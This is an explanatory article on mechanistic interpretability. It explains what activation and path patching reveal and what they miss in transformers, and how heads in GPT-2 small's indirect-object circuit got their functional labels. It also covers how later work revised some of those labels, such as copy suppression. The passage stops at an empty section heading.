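# Locating a Behaviour in a Neural Network and Understanding the Computation Behind It

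## What a patching sweep finds and what it leaves unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the steps the network uses to turn an input into an output. Researchers try to recover those steps. They usually begin with localisation, which means finding the parts of a network that a behaviour depends on. The standard tool is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes.

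A list of important parts does not explain how they produce a behaviour. *S^3martCirc* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of analysis, describes the usual workflow as "where-then-what" and calls the interpretation step subjective and hard to scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of the field, also treats localisation as a useful start but not a sufficient analysis on its own. Localisation is insufficient because of what the parts are and what patching measures.

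### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in instead of overwriting them. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream, and every layer reads its input from it. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the subject of many of the founding case studies, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

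A layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe a head's weights as two matrix products. The QK matrix (query and key) sets where the head "attends", meaning which positions it takes information from. For a position i and each position j up to and including i, it yields a score, and a normalising step turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one. The OV matrix (output and value) sets what the head writes from there. With x_j for the residual stream at position j, the head adds this to the residual stream at position i:

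output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

So a head can matter because of where it attends, because of what its OV matrix extracts, or because of both.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes each position's vector separately through many simple nonlinear units, called neurons, and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

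In this literature, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, usually an attention head or an MLP layer.

### From ablation to patching

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Many later studies reuse this task, called indirect object identification (IOI). The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

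Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) prefer the logit difference to probabilities. A component that makes names in general more likely raises both names' logits, so its effect cancels out in the difference. Contributions to the residual stream also add up almost linearly in the logits, whereas raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

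The bluntest way to test whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means removing its information and measuring how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to an average over many inputs, and resampling sets it to its value on another random input. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones as a constant. They used averages over sentences that mention three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the fact that a head is writing some name, but erases which name it is and the fact that a name occurs twice.

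Even with better averages, ablation can't isolate which kind of information a component handles. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations (its internal values on this input) reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does damage if the component handles any of this information. Patching lets the researcher choose which information to change. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language the same, while using activations from an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language but keeps the landmark.

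The procedure takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows. The clean run processes a prompt with a known right answer, and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run processes a similar prompt with a different answer. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation taken from the clean run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to the technique for non-experts, still teaches the same three runs. The result is a recovery score, where LD stands for the logit difference:

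recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores below 0 and above 1 also occur.

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the TransformerLens software library, gives real values for the two ends of the scale. On the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.337. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, and the same difference is −3.202. Suppose that restoring one head's clean output moves the corrupted run to −1.24 (a hypothetical value). The recovery is then (−1.24 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 1.962 / 6.539, or about 0.30 of the gap between the two prompts.

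A patch can score 0.49, near the middle of the scale, just by removing the model's preference between the two names, because that brings the logit difference to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive and advise checking the two logits separately.

### What a sweep returns

A patching sweep repeats the measurement over all components, or over all components and token positions, and ranks them by effect. In the TransformerLens notebook on the indirect object task, patching the residual stream shows that the information separating the two prompts is at the second mention of the repeated name through the early layers and moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8. Only a handful of the 144 heads have much effect. They fall into an early group (heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, where 3.0 means head 0 of layer 3, counting from zero), a middle group (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) and a late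 group (9.9, 10.7 and 11.10). Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the output towards the wrong name.

This is a discovery about the network that reading its outputs could not have yielded. But the ranking is less reliable than a heatmap makes it look. Zhang and Nanda reran the search with different corruptions and metrics, counting a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they swapped one name for the other and measured the logit difference, they detected one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the answer. When they instead added random noise to the repeated name and measured probability, they detected none of the three. Every head they did detect was among those Wang and colleagues had found, so the main problem was missed heads.

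The direction of patching also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy case in which component C fires only if A and B both fire. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of A and B, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either alone has no effect. Real networks contain redundant components like these, and a one-at-a-time sweep that tests only for necessity will underestimate their importance.

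Researchers generally use the ranking to propose a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that they hold responsible for the behaviour. They test its faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing its performance with the full model's; the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues keeps 87% of the logit difference. They also give each component a functional label, a short name or description of what it does, such as "name mover head" or "induction head". The faithfulness test doesn't check whether these labels are right, because renaming the heads wouldn't change the 87%.

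### Three open questions

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, and explicitly excludes what those parts compute. The recovery of 0.30 for the hypothetical head is therefore evidence that the head matters for the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the head computes.

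The patching score doesn't show whether the head's output represents a name or a position. Between "John and Mary … John" and "John and Mary … Mary", the right answer changes from Mary to John and also from the second name to the first, so the score would be the same in either case. A different corrupted prompt can separate the two possibilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with "Mary and John … Mary", the answer changes to John but is still the second name.

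Suppose further tests show that the head carries a name. It could either copy the name it attends to into the output or suppress the competing name. The logit difference doesn't distinguish between these transformations, because raising "Mary" by one logit changes it by the same amount as lowering "John" by one logit.

A patching sweep also leaves unexplained why the parts together yield the right answer. On sentences of the kind Wang and colleagues used, the rules "output the name that occurs only once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" both always succeed. The rules give different results on sentences that repeat both names, but a sweep over the original sentences cannot show which rule the network uses. An explanation has to identify the rule and show why the network's version of it works.

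By design, patching cannot reveal part of any answer to that last question. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use prompts about the capitals of Italy and France. Patching between them can show what makes the network answer "Rome" rather than "Paris", but not how it comes to name a city at all, because it does that for both prompts. There may also be no single rule to find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that examples within one task can rely on different mechanisms, which standard methods merge into one circuit.

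David Marr's levels of analysis, a framework from cognitive science, describe this gap. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies them to AI systems. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and algorithm it uses, and the implementational level is what physically carries them out. A sweep gives facts about implementation. The questions about representation and transformation belong to the algorithmic level, and explaining why the whole succeeds requires relating the algorithm to the problem.

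*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) considers it a trivial use of Marr's scheme to call a network's vectors its representations and its forward pass (the full calculation from input to output) its algorithm, because this leaves out what the vectors stand for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between Marr's levels of algorithm and implementation.

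### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Two small networks that compute exclusive-or show the gap exactly. Exclusive-or takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each network has one hidden layer of two units. The subtracting network has a unit for "a or b" and a unit for "a and b", and outputs the first minus the second. The adding network has a unit for "a and not b" and a unit for "b and not a", and outputs their sum.

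| Input (a, b) | OR | AND | OR − AND | a and not b | b and not a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the right answer on every input, but they compute it differently. The subtracting network detects whether at least one bit is on, then corrects for the case where both are. The adding network detects each of the two ways the bits can differ.

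Patching the whole hidden layer makes either network return the right answer for the input that supplied the activations, because the output depends on nothing else. With four possible inputs for the run that supplies the activations and four for the run that receives them, there are 16 pairs, and the two networks agree on all of them. No experiment that treats the whole layer as a single unit can distinguish the two networks.

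Patching a single unit can distinguish the two networks. If we copy the first unit's value from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0), the subtracting network outputs 1, because its first unit, OR, becomes 1 while its AND unit stays at 0. The adding network still outputs 0, because its first unit, "a and not b", is 0 on both inputs.

However, sweeping over smaller units distinguishes the two networks only with the right inputs. Suppose the clean input is (1,0), the corrupted input is (0,0), and recovery is measured on the output instead of the logit difference. In both networks, the first unit has a recovery of 1 and the second a recovery of 0. Because the sweeps are identical, a researcher who ran only this contrast might wrongly label the first unit "detects a" in both networks. The sweeps differ when the clean input is (0,1), since the OR unit again recovers everything and the "a and not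 b" unit recovers nothing. An ordinary sweep would never include the pair (1,1) and (0,0), because both inputs have the answer 0, which makes the denominator of the recovery formula zero.

In large networks too, a sweep constrains the algorithm only as finely as its units and input contrasts allow. Finer units can show what a sweep over whole heads cannot. For example, the TransformerLens notebook patches attention weights and values separately and finds that the early and late heads matter through where they attend, and the middle heads through what they carry. But nobody knows in advance which units are the right ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the choice of component as still under debate. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that heads and layers are natural units, since one head can serve several functions and one representation can span several layers. Researchers can instead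 patch directions in the vector space that match no single neuron, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that finding such directions takes an extra tool, such as a trained classifier.

The result of a patching sweep can depend on which inputs the researcher contrasts, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They tested the model on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the token N in the input to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same for head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. When they instead patched in activations from a prompt with a different number, the rate stayed at about 88% for both heads. They guess that the two heads help to recognise that a number is present, whichever number it is. A sweep that only swaps one number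 for another would miss this function.

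## How components get functional labels

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task is still the standard example of naming a network's parts. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on the design of attention layers, calls it "the canonical worked example" of head-level circuit discovery. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes, each named for what its heads are thought to do. Some of these names held up in experiments that could have proved them wrong, but others are based on little more than where a head attends.

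Wang and colleagues compare the network with a simple algorithm for the task, which finds every name in the sentence, discards the name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. The table gives the classes for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Claimed function |
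|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" → first "John" | record which token came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → word after first "John" | same as the duplicate token heads, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final token → second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
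| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final token → "Mary" | copy the attended name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final token → "Mary" | lower the score of the attended name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final token → names, varying by head | replace the name movers when they are ablated |

### Path patching

Patching a head's whole output measures its total effect, including everything that later heads do with that output. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what each head acts on directly, so they devised path patching, which measures the effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver) along direct routes only. It takes four runs:

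1. Run the model on a task prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names and save those activations too.
3. Run the task prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the second run and every other attention head frozen at its value from the first. Record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run the task prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded value and letting everything after it compute as usual. Measure the logit difference.

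Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route through them. The receiver can be the final residual stream, which sets the logits, or the input to another head's queries, keys or values. Queries and keys determine where that head attends, and values determine what it reads from there. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts and worked backwards, first finding the heads that act on the logits and then the heads that act on those heads.

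A large drop in the logit difference shows that the sender passes on information the receiver depends on. It doesn't identify that information, because the sentence with three unrelated names simultaneously changes which names appear, whether one repeats and where the repeat is. Every label in the table therefore needed further evidence.

### Name movers and negative name movers

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Path patching therefore shows only that the first three heads directly favour the right answer and the other two directly oppose it.

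The name "name mover" comes from the hypothesis that the first three heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues found that these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59 from the final token. Across 500 samples, they also found a correlation above 0.81 between how much a head attends to a name and how far its output points in the direction that raises that name's logit. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head's output is its attention multiplied by what the OV matrix extracts, so the two will rise together whenever the OV matrix writes the attended name with any consistency.

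The third measurement, the copy score, tests the OV matrix itself. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream x_n at the position of a name n, just after the first MLP layer, and calculated what a head would write if it gave that position all its attention:

scores = W_U · LN(W_OV · x_n)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, and LN is the normalising step before it. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which n is among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%.

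The copy score makes "copies the name it attends to" one of the best-supported labels in the circuit, because a head could have had the large direct effect and the attention pattern and still failed this test. But the score assumes that the residual stream after the first MLP layer resembles what the head receives nine or ten layers later, and it covers only names. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact repeat, most of the name movers and backup heads also raised the logit of the correct next token, so these heads probably do more than move names.

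The negative name movers have the same attention pattern as the name movers but write in the opposite direction. Their copy score is 98% when the sign of the OV matrix is reversed, against 12% for an average head, which supports this description of what they write. Wang and colleagues speculate that a network might contain such heads to hedge its predictions, which would reduce the training penalty when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more specific account of these heads.

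### S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The label "S-inhibition" therefore describes how intervening on these four heads changed the attention of the name movers, whose role the team had already tested.

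The four heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They could be passing on the name, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it stands, or the position of its first mention, so that the name movers avoid that place whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from altered sentences. A sentence with new names in the same places keeps the position signal and randomises the name signal. Swapping "Mary" with the first "John" does the reverse: it keeps the name and inverts the position. The resulting logit differences were:

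| | Position kept | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the six values well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 when the position signal is kept and −1 when it is inverted. S_tok is 1 when the name signal is kept, 0 when it is random and −1 when it is inverted. When the name signal is kept and the position signal is inverted, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value is −0.99. Both signals matter, but position matters more than twice as much as the name.

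This experiment shows what the heads' output represents, which a sweep does not. Wang and colleagues suspect that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding text to the start of the sentence barely changes the logit difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They don't know how the network encodes that distance, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

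### The early heads

The S-inhibition heads deliver the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so earlier heads must have moved that information to the second "John". Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into two classes by attention pattern alone. They labelled heads 0.1 and 3.0 duplicate token heads because these attend from the second "John" to the first. They labelled heads 5.5 and 6.9 induction heads because these attend to the word after the first "John".

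Earlier work had defined an induction head as one that, on text of the form [A][B] … [A], attends from the second [A] to [B] and raises the logit of [B]. It depends on a previous token head, which has already written at [B]'s position that [A] came before it. When Wang and colleagues used path patching with the induction heads' keys as the receiver, they found two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, that attend mostly to the preceding token.

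For these three classes, they also measured attention outside the task's prompts, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by a repeat of the same tokens. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy, and among the 20 heads that contributed most to the next token. Because the tokens were random, these patterns can't be a side effect of the task's sentences about two people and a gift.

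But for the previous token and duplicate token heads, these tests cover only where the heads attend, not what they write. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time to check whether the QK matrix of a duplicate token head detects matching tokens, whether its OV matrix copies positional information, and whether the weights of the induction heads implement induction.

Another experiment measured what the duplicate token and induction heads contribute to this task. Patching their outputs from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. In this circuit, the induction heads supply a position rather than predicting a token, the behaviour they are named after. The label accurately describes heads 5.5 and 6.9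 on random sequences but not in this task, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads supply the position.

Three heads that share these class names, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have the weakest evidence for their labels. Wang and colleagues found them through their effect on the S-inhibition heads' keys, and call them "fuzzy" because their attention spreads over several tokens. Head 5.8 gives the word after the first "John" an attention weight below 0.1, and head 0.10 does not stand out on the random sequences. The claim that these heads amplify the position signal is a conjecture.

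### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for missing heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again on the ablated network and found other heads now acting directly on the logits. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

The eight heads share a functional label and an effect after an ablation, but their behaviour before the ablation varies. Four resemble name movers, two (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both, one (11.2) prefers the first "John", and one (9.7) attends to the second.

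Wang and colleagues guessed that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole reason. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it on ordinary text in several model families. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

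The word "backup" may also mislead, because it suggests a head that starts working only when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this on the same circuit in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They shifted the activations of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps towards their values on a prompt with the names exchanged, rather than deleting the heads. If the backup heads worked like a switch, they would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. Instead, four of the six backup heads in layers 10 and 11 changed their contribution in proportion to the shift, and the other two showed no measurable response in the main analysis. On this reading, the four heads already counteract the name movers in the intact network, and ablating the name movers releases them from doing so. This explanation fits the data better than a switch does, but the evidence comes from a handful of heads on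 one task.

### What the three criteria test

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit as a whole against three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the heads in the set K. Let F(X) be the mean logit difference after mean ablation of every head outside X.

Faithfulness asks that |F(M) − F(C)| be small. The gap is 0.46, the 13% that the circuit fails to reproduce.

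A circuit C is complete if it also stays similar to the model M when the same heads are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits and succeeds if either one works. A circuit consisting of only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because if K is that whole subcircuit, what remains of the circuit fails while the model still succeeds with the other copy. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. When they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

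Minimality requires that the circuit C contain no superfluous heads. For every head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v after K makes a clear difference, measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Removing induction head 5.5 after the other three induction heads lowers the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Removing backup head 11.9 after the name movers and negative heads lowers it from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference. All 26 heads have an effect at least that large.

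Completeness and minimality, like faithfulness, test which heads belong in the circuit, and renaming the heads would leave the scores unchanged. The class labels are used only as a convenient way to choose sets of heads to remove. The results also leave some choice about which heads to include. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative, backup and fuzzy heads, has a faithfulness gap of about 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. It does worse on completeness when the removed set K is random or a whole class, but the two circuits fail about equally badly when K is deliberately chosen. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses another criterion, under which three heads in GPT-2 small are enough to carry the answer.

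The criteria also leave out the MLP layers, which make up half of the network. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and they kept every MLP layer running in all three tests. An appendix reports that ablating the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the later layers does little, but ablating all of them brings the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. The task therefore depends on computation that the 26 labels don't cover. The MLP layers also affect the labels themselves, because path patching counts a route through MLP layers as direct. When a head "directly" changes another head's queries, an MLP layer may have transformed the signal on the way.

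### From effect to name

Many later papers name components in the same way, but with fewer checks. A researcher finds the heads with large effects, looks at where those heads attend on the task's own prompts, perhaps projects their outputs onto the vocabulary, and picks a name that describes a general function. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models a written account of someone turning on the spot and asked what object that person would end up facing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, they used path patching to find the important heads and ablation to confirm that performance depends on them. They then named heads based on their attention patterns, calling one that attends to all the candidate answers the "proposal head" and two that attend to the answer the model goes on to give "answer decision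 heads".

Path patching supports the claim that these heads matter when the last turn changes direction, but it can't establish that they represent anything general. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads once by causal effect and once by how well their outputs encode the same concept across question formats. The top 20 heads in each ranking had almost no overlap.

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from on the prompts examined, but not what it reads there, because the residual stream at one token also holds information from other tokens. For example, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and read the position of the first. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out that the pattern also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the name movers attend to the right answer because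 the S-inhibition heads have directed their attention there. An "answer decision head" identified by its attention could likewise be attending to an answer that earlier components had already selected.

A head can attend heavily to a token while contributing nothing, because its attention weights must sum to one and so have to go somewhere. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a finding that almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3 model goes to the start-of-text marker. Researchers commonly interpret attention to this marker as a sign that a head is inactive.

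A head can also attend to a relevant word without contributing much to the answer. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied pattern completion, such as continuing AAABAAA with B. Many heads attend to the symbol that occurs only once, which is also the answer in five of the eight patterns. Removing 800 of these "novelty heads" from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Heads that drive the answer attend to the same symbol on those five patterns. Pinier and colleagues state that their names for heads describe attention profiles, not established functions.

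Projecting a head's output onto the vocabulary shows which tokens' logits it would raise or lower if nothing later changed that output. This works well for name movers, which act directly on the logits, but helps little with a duplicate token head, whose output is a position for other heads to use. Even a readable projection doesn't establish a component's causal role. Ahmad and colleagues searched four models for neurons and other weight directions that promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", then measured their effect on true-or-false questions. One or two directions in each model accounted for more than half of the effect. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed against the model's answer.

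Linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations, are another common source of labels. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Yang and colleagues' probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The turns were easy to recover because the prompts state them outright. Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that attend to repeated symbols. The model's accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads every time.

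A component's name usually implies more than the observations behind it show. "Induction head" or "answer decision head" suggests what the head does on all text, when the evidence covers one family of prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a head they had identified as an induction head in a small model also raised the probability of earlier tokens in general, even without matching context. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, criticise giving each head one name, because a head can do different things on different inputs. They also note that current tools for automatic naming produce plausible descriptions even for random features, so automation doesn't remove the problem. A head may also be the wrong thing to name. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split one model's attention weights into simpler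 parts and found that none of the parts that set attention lay within a single head, though it treats this as indirect evidence that the computation is spread out.

More careful studies test a label in ways that could show it to be wrong. Yang and colleagues did this for an "unknown head", which attends to the word "unknown" in the prompt. The attention disappeared when they told the model to use an unrelated word for undecidable cases, and returned when they used the Chinese word for "unknown". Ablating the head cut the share of "unknown" answers from 65.78% to 40.73%. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) goes further by assigning labels and testing them on separate prompts. It uses paired interventions to label each head as supporting or suppressing the right answer, fixes those labels, and then ablates the heads on 500 prompts that were not used to choose them. The labels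 describe a head's effect on the answer, but not how the head produces it.

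## Functional labels that later studies revised

Later studies have revised several of the best-known functional labels. Some broadened a label because the component did the same thing on far more text than the original task, which left the original finding intact. Others split a label that covered components with different functions. Still others rejected a label, and with it the original finding, because the component did not do what its name implied.

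### Broadened: negative name movers and copy suppression

The label "negative name mover" accurately describes heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, but it leaves a puzzle: why would training produce heads that work against the right answer? In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They concluded that its main role is not specific to names. They call that role copy suppression, and it has three steps:

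1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On ordinary text, copying an earlier word is often a mistake, so head 10.7 lowers the model's average loss by suppressing copied words. In the indirect object task, the name movers copy "Mary", which is the right answer, but head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other copied word.

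McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions for which head 10.7 mattered most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the cases they sampled, a token from the context was already among the model's ten most likely predictions, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

They then tested steps 2 and 3 in the head's weights. For step 3, they calculated what the head writes when it attends to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary:

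logit changes = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

Here MLP₀(W_E) is the output of the first MLP layer for each token on its own, and W_U again turns vectors into logits. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token is among the ten that the head suppresses most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The weights also predict behaviour on real text, where a token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

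For step 2, McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query that contained only the prediction of one token and compared its attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest score went to the predicted token. But GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might just match identical tokens, as a duplicate token head does. To check this, they repeated the test with the current token as the query instead of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, so the head does respond to predictions.

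Finally, they removed everything from head 10.7 except the proposed mechanism. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They compared the result with ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the intact model's, averaged over OpenWebText. A score of 0% means the proposed mechanism does no better than removing the head, and 100% means it reproduces the head's effect completely. Copy suppression scores 76.9%. Restricting only where the head reads from gives 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gives 81.1%, so most of the missing effect lies in what the head writes. Part of it is probably the suppression of related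 words. For example, after attending to "prisons", the head can lower the prediction for "prison" more than for "prisons".

The 76.9% is a generous estimate. When McDougall and colleagues measured the absolute change in the model's loss, copy suppression explained 45%. Many other late heads scored above 50% on the restrictions that make up the test, although none scored as high as head 10.7. The test also lets the head keep its real attention weights for the selected tokens. When the researchers recalculated those weights from the model's predictions alone, only 25% of the effect remained. Allowing for related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for each token raised this to 61%. Something else in the query therefore affects where the head attends. The researchers do not know what it represents, and they cannot say exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a word.

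Most of the evidence for the broader label could have been gathered in 2022. Wang and colleagues had already found that head 10.7's OV matrix copies names with the sign reversed, and they had run the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head lowers the logit of the correct next token on such sequences more than any other head does, even though the sequences contain no indirect objects. Testing the head on ordinary text would have revealed the wider pattern, and analysing its QK matrix would have suggested the cause.

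The older label, "negative name mover", correctly describes what head 10.7 does on the indirect object task, and it still works well enough for explaining that task alone. Copy suppression includes the older description as a special case and adds predictions that did not follow from it. For example, ablating the name movers should weaken the effect of the negative heads, because there is then less copying to suppress. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do respond in this way, and they account for 39% of the network's compensation for the missing name movers.

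### How suppression develops in training

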